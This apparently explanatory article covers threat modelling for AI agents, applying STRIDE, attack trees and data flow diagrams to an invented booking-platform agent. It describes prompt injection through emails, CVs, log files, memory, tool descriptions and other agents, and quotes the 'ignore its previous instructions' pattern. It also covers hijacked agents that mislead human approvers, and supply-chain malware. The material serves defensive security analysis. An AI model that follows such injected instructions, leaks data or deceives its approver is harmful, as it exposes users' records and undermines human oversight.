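# Threat modelling for AI agents, and how it differs from compliance governance

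## What threat modelling is and how AI agents work

Threat modelling is a practice from software security in which the people who build or run a system work out what could go wrong, how it could happen, and what they will do about it. Teams now also apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, an email account or a database.

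Organisations also handle the risks of AI through compliance governance, which is the set of policies, roles, records and checks they use to meet laws or standards, such as the EU's AI Act, and to show that they do. A threat modeller works out how a particular system could cause harm, while a compliance officer checks whether the organisation has met its obligations and can prove it to an auditor or regulator. The same people sometimes do both jobs with some of the same documents, so it is easy to mistake a complete compliance file for evidence that a system is secure.

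### Four questions

The term "threat modelling" covers both an activity and a document. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is usually a diagram, which a team can check for problems before writing the code, when changes are still easy to make.

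The team writes the document as it works. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium's security group, lists three things the document needs: a description of the system, with a picture of the components and the data flowing between them; a discussion of the threats; and a discussion of the responses. The guide is meant for people who write web standards, but nothing in the list is specific to the web.

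Four questions guide threat modelling. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, by the consultant Adam Shostack (2024), explains how their wording developed between 2006 and 2014 and why it is so plain.

1. "What are we working on?" The team settles the scope, often with a sketch on a whiteboard. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building", because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change.
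2. "What can go wrong?" The word "threat" is missing on purpose, so that executives and engineers can both answer without arguing over terms. Teams that want more structure use an aid such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" A fix is only one possible answer. W3C lists four: eliminate the threat or the asset, reduce the threat, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. In Shostack's example, a firm that collects pictures of identity cards at sign-up and never uses them again can simply stop collecting them.
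4. "Did we do a good enough job?" This is the Manifesto's wording. Shostack, who is one of its authors, still prefers "a good job". "Good enough" helps beginners, in Shostack's view, but it draws attention away from the long run, for instance from whether outside testers find fewer flaws as time goes on.

Threat models go out of date. W3C calls them living documents, which a team has to update whenever it adds or changes a function. The Threat Modeling Manifesto values "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance", though it grants that compliance of this kind has some value.

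### An agent on a booking platform

To answer the first question for an AI agent, a team has to know what the agent consists of and what it can reach. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through one invented deployment in full. The deployment's settings follow the documented features and defaults of OpenClaw, a real open-source personal agent.

A solo developer runs a small online booking platform and sells it to businesses. The developer's AI agent, OpenClaw, runs on their workstation and uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. The developer sends it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, such as to check the latest sign-ups or deploy a fix to staging. Through an email plugin, the agent also reads and answers customers' support messages on the developer's behalf. It can run shell commands, browse the web, read and edit files, send messages, and search a long-term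 memory. Its working folder holds the product's source code and a file with the password to the live production database. The agent queries this database from the shell, and the customer-facing website, payment software and reporting dashboard all depend on it. Sandboxing, which would confine the agent's commands to an isolated environment, is off by default, and nobody approves the agent's actions before they happen.

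Suppose the developer asks over Telegram why a customer is getting errors. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that links the messaging channels, the model and the tools, adds the question to the model's context. The context is all the text the model has to work from at that moment, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. If the model responds with a tool call, say a database query, ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the context. The model processes the whole context again, with the customer's record in it, and generates the next call, perhaps a search through the source code. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without calling another tool.

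In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) see this loop as a fundamental change in the security problem. A chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person or another program acts on it, whereas an agent's bad choice can directly change a file or a database record. The agent may later read that changed record and base its next choice on it.

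Most agents have more than the bare loop. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open community of software-security practitioners, describes the usual additions:

- Memory can be short-term, lasting one session, or long-term, carrying over from one session to the next.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect tools. The agent acts as the client and each tool sits behind a server, so a developer can add a tool without writing a special connection for it.
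- Delegation splits the work among several agents, often with one coordinating agent that hands out subtasks. A further standard, Agent2Agent, covers the messages between them.

The booking agent has long-term memory but works alone. It could store a sentence from an email on Monday, and that sentence could shape a database query on Friday, when the email is no longer in the context. If the agent could delegate, the same sentence could also reach other agents. Baek and colleagues therefore argue that a security analysis has to cover the whole system, not just the model.

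### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can attack the model without access to the recruiter's system by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

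In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and the people who use them.

The trick works because the model receives everything in its context as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers divide the sequence with labels that mark each stretch as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Training teaches the model to rank these, obeying the user and treating tool output only as information. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way to predict the next token.

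Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so the database can't treat the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, and that prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed.

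Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how a model represents the labels internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to detect which label surrounds a piece of text. The training passages were identical under every label, so the probe could learn nothing from their wording. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels in place, the probe put the chance that this text was the model's reasoning at 85 percent on average. The figure was 83 percent with all the labels removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation labelled as a user's message, which showed that the style of the text had outweighed its label.

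The same measure predicts whether an attack will work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time where the model's confusion about roles was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model. This is good news for the booking platform, but the browser result comes from a fixed list of scenarios in Anthropic's own software, whereas the developer runs a Claude model inside OpenClaw with a community-written email plugin. A 2 percent success rate also leaves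 a real risk when a customer can send as many emails as they like. A threat modeller can reasonably rate injection as less likely on such a model, but still has to consider what a successful injection could do.

Specialists describe prompt injection differently, but they agree that the damage depends mostly on what the agent is able to do. Van hamme and colleagues compare it to code injection because the injected text runs with whatever powers the agent has. David C thinks this comparison misleads people into expecting a clean fix, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its greater authority for them. For example, a customer of the booking platform who cannot query the production database could email the agent, which can, and try to trick it into running a query.

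### The basic terms

The rest of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. Much of it appears in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012. Van hamme and colleagues adapted the guide for agents.

An asset is something worth protecting. Van hamme and colleagues list seven on the booking platform: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the files in the working folder, the agent's conversation history and memory, the agent software itself, the production database, and the platform's end users. End users are included because the agent writes to customers in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could exploit customers' trust in the developer to get their passwords.

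A threat is an event or circumstance that could harm an asset, such as a stranger obtaining the customer records. A threat source is the person, group or condition that could cause the harm. The booking platform has four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider who plants text on web pages, and accidents. NIST counts human error and equipment failure as threat sources alongside hostile attacks, and notes that several sources can cause the same event. For example, an attacker could corrupt the booking records, and so could the agent by running a badly written query.

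A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Here, the model can't reliably tell instructions from quoted text, and the agent has unrestricted access to the database. The harm requires both vulnerabilities, because a model that follows a stranger's instructions but can't reach the database doesn't endanger customer records. NIST recommends studying vulnerabilities together for this reason. In W3C's account, an attack carries out a threat by exploiting a vulnerability, with some impact on an asset.

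The attack surface is every point where an outsider's input or influence can reach the system. For the booking agent, it includes the support inbox, any web page the agent opens, and Telegram, where outsiders can send messages. The developer cannot close the inbox because the agent has to read customers' email to do its job.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the boundary around a container (a closed-off environment for running software). Data that crosses a trust boundary may need checking before anything relies on it. A support email crosses one when it reaches the developer's workstation, but a conventional check may find little wrong with it, because the sender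 is a real customer and the message is a valid email. The email then enters the same context as the developer's instructions. A threat modeller can draw a boundary between the two on the diagram, but no mechanism inside the AI model reliably enforces it.

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. If the booking agent could reach only a test database of invented customers, an injected email would be just as likely to fool the model, but the risk to real customers' records would be far smaller. A mitigation is a change that lowers the likelihood or impact of a specific threat. For example, the developer could give the agent a read-only database account, so that neither an attacker nor a faulty query could alter the bookings through it. The agent could still read the customer records and email them to somebody. The risk that remains after a mitigation is called residual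 risk. A standard may also require restricted database accounts, in which case the measure is a control, a safeguard that the standard names and an auditor can check. The auditor can confirm that the account is read-only without asking where the agent might send what it reads.

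## System diagrams, STRIDE and attack trees applied to an agent

The picture at the start of a threat model is usually a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, where it goes and where it stays. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, an introduction to Microsoft's method, use these symbols:

- A circle stands for a process, meaning a program that handles data.
- Two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or a database.
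- A rectangle stands for an external entity, a person or service outside the system that supplies or receives data.
- A one-way arrow stands for a data flow.
- A dotted line stands for a trust boundary.

Van hamme and colleagues' diagram of the booking platform routes everything through OpenClaw's gateway. Telegram messages and emails flow in and out of the gateway. It also exchanges data with the Claude model, which is hosted by Anthropic, and with a tool engine, which runs shell commands and handles files. The data stores include the working folder, the long-term memory, the credentials and the production database.

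Hernan and colleagues give some rules for checking a drawing like this. Every data store needs a writer and a reader, and data can only move through a process. Applying the first rule to the booking platform's long-term memory means identifying its writer, which is the agent. The agent writes from whatever is in its context, which may include a stranger's email. An analyst who assumed that only the developer filled the memory would miss this.

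Trust boundaries are the most subjective part of the diagram, because people trust each other with some things and not others. Hernan and colleagues point out that you may trust your dentist with your teeth but not your spark plugs. Similarly, the developer trusts a customer to report an error in a booking, but not to decide which queries run on the database.

### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in the 1990s. Each kind violates a property that a secure system should have. Shostack reports in *STRIDE chart* (2007) that Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm threats, and that brainstorming worked much better once they had some structure. The definitions and examples below follow Shostack's chart.

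| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Changing a program file on a disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone who may not see it | Publishing a list of customers on a website |
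| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service worse or unavailable | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | Letting a remote internet user run commands |

The analyst considers each element of the diagram in turn and asks which of the six STRIDE categories of threat could occur there. Hernan and colleagues shorten the work by matching categories to types of element. All six apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, while only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities.

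Applying the method to the booking platform gives the following threats. Most come from Van hamme and colleagues, who start from each asset and consider how someone could harm it, rather than using STRIDE.

| Element | Type | Category | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | External entity | Spoofing | An outsider messages the agent on Telegram, and the agent treats the message as the developer's. |
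| Customer | External entity | Repudiation | A customer asks by email to cancel a booking and later denies it. The developer can't show which message led to the cancellation. |
| Reply on Telegram | Data flow | Information disclosure | The agent's reply contains an image link with customer records in the address. Telegram loads the image automatically, which sends the records to an attacker's server. |
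| Long-term memory | Data store | Tampering | The agent saves a false instruction from an email and follows it in later sessions. |
| Production database | Data store | Tampering | An injected or faulty query cancels bookings that customers have paid for. |
| Production database | Data store | Denial of service | A query that pairs every booking with every other booking uses up the database's capacity and takes the website down. |
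| Gateway | Process | Spoofing | An attacker uses the agent to write to customers in the developer's name and ask for their passwords. |
| Gateway | Process | Elevation of privilege | A customer's email gets the agent to run a database query that the customer has no right to run. |

Several of these threats, including impersonation, missing records and runaway queries, would be familiar to an analyst who has never worked on AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework MAESTRO* proposes an alternative to STRIDE, though it still calls STRIDE a good starting point for many projects. But a single malicious email could set off most of these threats, and the table's separate rows don't show how one leads to another.

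### Attack trees

An attack tree does show these connections, by working backwards from one harmful outcome to the steps that lead to it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses the example of opening a safe. That goal goes at the top, and below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. An attacker needs only one of these, so the goal is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. This is an AND node, because the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

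A defender can block an AND node by blocking any one of its steps, but has to block every alternative under an OR node. Schneier marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works up the tree by these rules. In the example, the two attacks that remain are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Analysts can pass costs or likelihoods up the tree similarly.

A tree for the theft of customer records from the booking platform, simplified from Van hamme and colleagues, looks like this:

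- **Goal: an attacker obtains customer records (AND)**
  - Make the model follow the attacker's instructions (OR)
    - through hidden text in an email attachment
    - through a web page the agent opens
    - through a file in the working folder
    - through a message sent to the agent on Telegram
  - Get the records out (OR)
    - with a shell command that uploads them
    - in an email the agent sends
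    - in an image link that Telegram loads automatically
    - in an ordinary link that the developer has to click

Suppose the developer puts the agent's shell commands in a sandbox with no network access. This stops the upload, but the other three exits stay open because the gateway sends emails and Telegram messages from outside the sandbox.

Drawing a tree can also correct a team's idea of where the danger is. Users of PGP, a program for encrypting email, worried about how long their encryption keys should be. Schneier drew a tree of the ways to read someone's encrypted message and found that key length hardly mattered, since an attacker could more easily record what the victim typed.

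According to *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a guide based on security reviews of agents, the hard part of building an attack tree is choosing the goal. If the goal is "attacker compromises the agent", the branches are just as vague, and workshop participants end up listing every control they know. Schneider recommends writing the goal as a user story, the form product teams use to describe features. For the booking platform, one could be: "As a malicious customer, I want the agent to email me other customers' records, so that I can sell them." Schneider also treats the agent as a possible adversary, both when it goes wrong on its own and when somebody turns it against its user. Teams tend to forget the hijacked agent, which may appear to be working normally.

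No attack tree is certain to be complete. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, several times over months if necessary. Van hamme and colleagues accept the same limit, but note that the tree's structure makes gaps easier to repair. When someone discovers a new way to get data out of an agent, the analyst can see at once which goals it affects.

Two other methods have a different scope. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a complete procedure that starts with the organisation's business objectives and ends with an analysis of risk. *Threat Modelling from First Principles* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, describes it as risk-centred, with seven stages. LINDDUN covers privacy, which Van hamme and colleagues leave out of their analysis but call an important complement to it. Its name stands for a list of privacy threats,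 including linking, identifying and unawareness. Suppose a customer mentions an illness when cancelling a booking, and the agent stores this in its long-term memory. No attacker is involved, but the customer may not know that the agent now holds this health information. LINDDUN also lists non-repudiation as a threat, because being unable to deny something can harm a person.

### Where STRIDE strains

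Going through a diagram element by element works best when each element has a fixed job. The security firm Bishop Fox's article *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) illustrates this with a corporate flight-booking agent. If the agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database, STRIDE is enough, since an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. But if the agent also calls outside vendors' systems and works with the company's approval records, it is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and a system that should trust it for one task may need to treat it as an attacker in another. Some organisations therefore start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

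The same ambiguity affects the booking platform's diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines an external entity as something outside your direct control, and a Claude model that runs at Anthropic fits this definition. But an analyst who draws the model that way and follows Hernan and colleagues' matching will check it only for spoofing and repudiation. Drawing it as a process adds a check for elevation of privilege, the category that best describes a hijacked agent.

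Another difficulty is that an agent can treat incoming data as instructions. Shostack's 2007 examples of tampering are a changed file and a changed network packet. A prompt injection in a support email does its harm without any such change, exactly as the customer wrote it. On a data flow diagram, the arrow from the customer to the gateway looks like any other data arrow, so the analyst has to remember that it can also carry commands.

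Harm can also come from a chain of actions that are each permitted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise an email thread. One email contains a false instruction to also forward the thread to all the user's contacts. Reading, summarising and forwarding are all normal for an email agent, so a filter that looks for harmful content may not detect the attack.

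Schneider shows how a component-by-component review can miss such a chain. In a typical review of a company's AI assistant, the mailbox requires a login, the search function filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes, but EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, let an attacker exploit this kind of system without breaking any of them and without a click from the victim. The attacker's text influenced what the assistant retrieved, then what it planned, then which tools it used.

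This weakness is older than AI agents. Hernan and colleagues conceded in their original account that showing each part of a system is safe does not prove the whole system is safe, and that threats often appear only when someone combines systems. Agents make the problem more common because the model combines tools in new ways each time it runs.

### Does STRIDE need more categories?

Some researchers fit the new attacks into STRIDE's six categories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of the software that runs agents, counts it as tampering when a model treats untrusted text as a trusted instruction. It splits tampering into two types, one for text entering the prompt and one for values that end up in an executed command. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps six categories but redefines them, so that tampering means poisoning data or models and elevation of privilege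 means bypassing a model's safety guardrails. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to real-world systems, also adapts the definitions to language models.

These analysts disagree about which STRIDE categories the attacks belong in. *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, from the security firm Sophos, lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. Two teams could therefore record the same flaw under different categories, which makes it hard to compare their threat models category by category. The difference matters less within one team. Hernan and colleagues advised "Don't get too hung up over the terminology" when they met a similar case, in which removing an entry from a list could count as tampering or denial of service.

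Others think the six categories leave something out. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, proposes STRIDE+LM, with two additions:

- "Lack of accountability" means that an agent acts without clear ownership, so nobody can tell who is responsible.
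- "Misunderstanding" means that a model misjudges a situation, either because it lacks context or because someone has interfered.

By Novack's count, 7 of 25 threats on OWASP's lists for language models and agents can fall into the new categories, and the other 18 fit the old ones. Novack recommends AI explainability as part of the remedy and works for Aiceberg, a company that sells it.

Bishop Fox uses STRIDE unchanged alongside MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into seven layers. It considers STRIDE useful for a broad view of everything around the agent and MAESTRO for examining the agent itself more closely. Threats can still be hard to classify with the layers. Bishop Fox places an agent's excessive access to approval records in the deployment layer in one example and in the security and compliance layer in another, and also calls it tampering under STRIDE. The article advises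 judging a threat model by whether it improves the system rather than by how closely it follows a framework.

### One hijacked goal, analysed both ways

Suppose a customer of the booking platform reports a failed payment and attaches a log file. The file contains a hidden instruction to look up everyone with the same error and send the list to an "engineering" address, on the grounds that the fault affects other accounts. While trying to help one customer, the agent reads the file, queries the database, writes a summary and emails it, which gives a stranger the details of many other customers.

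An analyst who applies STRIDE to each element, using the 2007 definitions, could easily miss this. The email comes from a real customer and nobody altered it in transit. The agent has permission to read the customer records and to send email. A careful analyst might still consider what the outgoing email could contain, but nothing in the procedure links that question to the attachment.

The result changes if the analyst follows the attacker's text across the diagram. A customer who has no right to query the database has caused a query, which is elevation of privilege in its original sense. Shostack's classic example was a remote internet user who could run commands, as this customer can. The final email is information disclosure. Schneider reaches the same conclusion about EchoLeak, which looks harmless when an analyst applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the analyst applies it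 to the whole path.

With ASTRIDE, the analyst would record prompt injection where the file enters the context and unsafe tool use at the database query. This helps an analyst who wouldn't otherwise think of prompt injection, but the analyst still needs "information disclosure" to describe the harm and has to work out how the entries connect. "Misunderstanding", from STRIDE+LM, applies more widely. It covers both the attack and an accident in which the agent misreads an ordinary request and sends the same list to the wrong person.

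STRIDE's six categories are enough to describe the attack in this case, but checking elements one at a time is a poor way to find it. A team could instead trace each source of untrusted text through the diagram, with or without a seventh category. Extra categories serve as reminders, and whether analysts need them depends on how many threats they miss without them.

### How many threats analysts find

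Hernan and colleagues admit that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. The most direct attempt comes from Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, they observed 57 computer science master's students using STRIDE to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in small teams with about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of threats from Microsoft's reference book. In the first two years, two experts independently judged the threats reported by ten teams.

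On average, these teams found 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. About four in five reported threats were correct (a precision of 0.81), but the teams found only about a third of the threats that applied (a recall of 0.36). They identified 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. The students considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, and their recall was slightly lower, at 0.31.

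These figures need some care because the participants were students who all worked on the same system. The experts counted misses against the threat catalogue, so a "missed threat" is an applicable catalogue entry that the team left out, not necessarily a weakness an attacker could exploit. However, the students had more training than many practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. The students also had a mature catalogue for a conventional system, whereas the booking platform's developer has to deal with newer kinds of attack.

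The teams may have missed some threats because there were so many to consider. Listing every applicable threat for every element would have produced 214 per team on average, for a diagram of about 14 elements. The teams left out repetitions, as Microsoft's guidance allows, but Scandariato and colleagues still had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the teams. This is a reason to be cautious about adding categories, since each one gives the analyst more to check.

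STRIDE did improve the students' thinking. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Beforehand, they assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they required strong passwords, encrypted connections and sessions that expire, and they considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake one. Scandariato and colleagues present this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams.

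In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied what happens when professionals use threat modelling in their own jobs. They trained 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city's computer systems. The training used Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy, rather than STRIDE. Each participant identified the asset their work most depended on, worked out what could disable it, and wrote a plan to protect it.

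None of the 25 participants had used a threat modelling framework before. When Stevens and colleagues asked how they had previously set priorities, seven named compliance frameworks and seven named defending important services such as the city's website. One participant who worked in governance said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment."

After an hour of teaching, the participants took 37 minutes on average to apply the method. They proposed 147 protective measures in total. They said 33 percent were new, 31 percent would improve existing defences, and the agency already had the rest in place. A month later, 20 of the 25 participants said they used threat modelling in their daily routine.

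Stevens and colleagues then examined 120 days of logs and incident reports from the measures the agency had adopted. These measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. They also helped staff find three previously unknown vulnerabilities in web servers, which the agency fixed. The agency had put the new defences where it previously had none, which makes it more plausible that the training led to these results.

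However, the study had no comparison group, so another method, or simply a few hours set aside to think about security, might have worked as well. The participants were volunteers, and two of the agency's own leaders judged the quality of their plans. Nobody had a complete list of threats, so the study can't show how many the participants missed. It is good evidence that threat modelling can lead people to make useful changes, but weak evidence about which method to choose.

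Automated tools might help catch missed threats. ASTRIDE is one such tool, as well as a set of threat categories. To build the tool, Bandara and colleagues trained several models to find threats in images of architecture diagrams, and used another language model to merge their answers. The training data was about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with threats marked on them.

Bandara and colleagues' evaluation is too limited to support their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". They report that the models' error fell during training but stayed higher on diagrams outside the training set, a sign of overfitting (learning the examples too closely to generalise well). They also show answers from before and after training. On one diagram, a model identified only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also identified poisoned context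 and unsafe tool use. They set aside about 200 diagrams, a sixth of the data, for testing, but give no precision or recall for them and don't compare the tool with human analysts.

*STRIDE-AI* includes an experiment that sent 50 malicious prompts, three times each, to a chatbot built on the small model Llama-3-8b. This measures how well the chatbot resists attack, not whether the framework helps an analyst find more threats. *ATAG* (2025) maps attacks on multi-agent applications as attack graphs, in which different routes can share steps. Its test cases, a trip planner and an automated email responder, resemble the booking agent more closely. They show that the method can depict an attack, but they don't compare it with another method.

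Controlled comparisons exist for ordinary software. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, compares analysing single elements with analysing the interactions between them, a choice close to the one that decided the support-ticket case. But nobody appears to have published an experiment in which analysts examine the same AI agent with STRIDE, with an extended version and with no framework. A team choosing a method for its agent has to rely on worked examples and studies of other kinds of system.

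## The attack surface of an agent

Before a team can trace untrusted text through its diagram, it needs to list the places where an outsider can influence an AI agent. These are the content the agent reads, its stored memory, the descriptions and results of its tools, its credentials, messages from other agents, the software it runs on, and the person who approves its actions.

Different attackers use different entry points. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents, describes five kinds of attacker:

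- an outsider who sends the agent prompts or links, as any user could
- a content provider, who controls a web page, document or email that the agent may read
- a supply-chain attacker, who tampers with software the agent depends on
- an insider with access to the agent's configuration or secrets
- somebody who has taken over a service the agent relies on, such as an email account

A malicious customer of the booking platform is a content provider, because the agent reads the support inbox.

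### What the agent reads and remembers

Emails, web pages and files are the easiest way to attack an agent, because the attacker needs no access to the system. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the hypothetical example of an email that asks someone's assistant to forward their password reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. The attacker could use those messages to take over the victim's other accounts. On the booking platform, a successful injection could reach the shell, the files and the production database.

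An attacker can set up an attack on an agent days before it happens. Dehghantanha describes a user who asks a coding agent to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for any AI to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The agent has good reason to read this file, and if it follows the instruction, the program runs with whatever access the agent's shell has. The user may never see the instruction.

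An attacker's text can also end up in the agent's memory if the agent saves part of an email or a web page. Baek and colleagues point out that the agent may later retrieve the false information as trusted evidence, and that repeated use can reinforce it. If several agents share a memory, the text can reach agents that never saw the original email or page.

Document collections carry a similar risk. In an example from Schneider, a technical document uploaded to a company's knowledge base contains hidden instructions. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks a question that matches the document, and the assistant retrieves them along with the answer.

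### Tools and credentials

A model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, which the tools' authors write. Schneider describes a developer who installs an MCP server for a package manager. The server's description contains a hidden instruction to send the user's keys to an outside address whenever somebody asks about dependencies. The agent leaks the keys but still answers the question correctly, so the developer notices nothing. One tool's description can also influence how the agent uses its other tools, because they all share a context. A tool's author can also change the tool after users have approved it, which is known as a rug pull.

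Attackers can also reach an agent through tool results. A compromised service can return false data or instructions, but a tool that hasn't been compromised can also deliver an attacker's text. The booking platform's own database could do this, since customers presumably fill in some of its fields, such as a "special requests" box. A developer who blocked every suspicious email would still have to consider what customers could type there.

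An attacker who has an agent's credentials can bypass the agent. Baek and colleagues note that anyone who steals an agent's access tokens gains its authority over the connected services. The booking agent's working folder contains a file with the password to the production database. If the agent emails that file to a stranger, the stranger may be able to log in directly, provided the database accepts connections from outside. The developer would then have to change the password, because fixing the agent alone would not keep the stranger out.

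A stolen credential gives an attacker whatever access its permissions allow. Dehghantanha warns about tokens with more permissions than the agent needs, because an attacker can use them to move between services or run up large cloud computing bills.

### Other agents and the person who approves

The booking agent works alone, but many systems divide work among several agents. Schneider describes a customer service system in which a triage agent sorts requests, a knowledge agent looks up information and a transaction agent changes accounts. In the example attack, a customer hides instructions in a request. The triage agent passes them on, the knowledge agent adds genuine information, and the transaction agent changes an account because the request came from agents it trusts. The attacker has thus changed an account through the agent most exposed to the public, and the supervising agent records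 the transaction as legitimate.

Attackers may also impersonate a trusted agent where identity checks are weak. Baek and colleagues describe attackers who intercept messages between two real agents and change, replay or withhold them.

A human approver is supposed to stop dangerous actions, but an attacker can mislead the approver or wear them out. If a hijacked agent writes the explanation that the approver reads, it can describe a theft of customer records as a routine report for the engineering team. It can also hide a dangerous request among dozens of harmless ones. Schneider suggests that when people approve more than 95 percent of requests, the organisation should increase its scrutiny.

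This entry point leads straight to the actions the developer considered too risky to automate. The booking platform has no approval step, so the entry point doesn't exist there yet. Adding an approval step would still be an improvement, but the developer should then add the approver to the threat model.

### Software dependencies

An agent depends on plugins, libraries and MCP servers that other people wrote, and a malicious one can do harm without manipulating the model.

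The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild was postmark-mcp, a package for sending email. It imitated an official library that the email company Postmark had published on GitHub but not on npm, the public registry where the imitation appeared. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, fifteen versions worked as they should. The next version, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server.

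Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The download count comes from the registry, but the other figures depend on Koi's assumptions about how many people used the package and how many emails they sent. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

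The agents that used postmark-mcp could not detect the theft because each email went out normally. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked its user's emails. The booking agent also relies on a community-written email plugin, so its developer is exposed to the same kind of attack.

The other incident involved a genuine package, LiteLLM, a library that many agent frameworks use to call language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM used Trivy to check its code, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable origin of the attack. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them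 to the attackers.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The first user complaint arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays a figure of 46,996 downloads, but over only 46 minutes. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the better guide. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so neither number is a count of victims.

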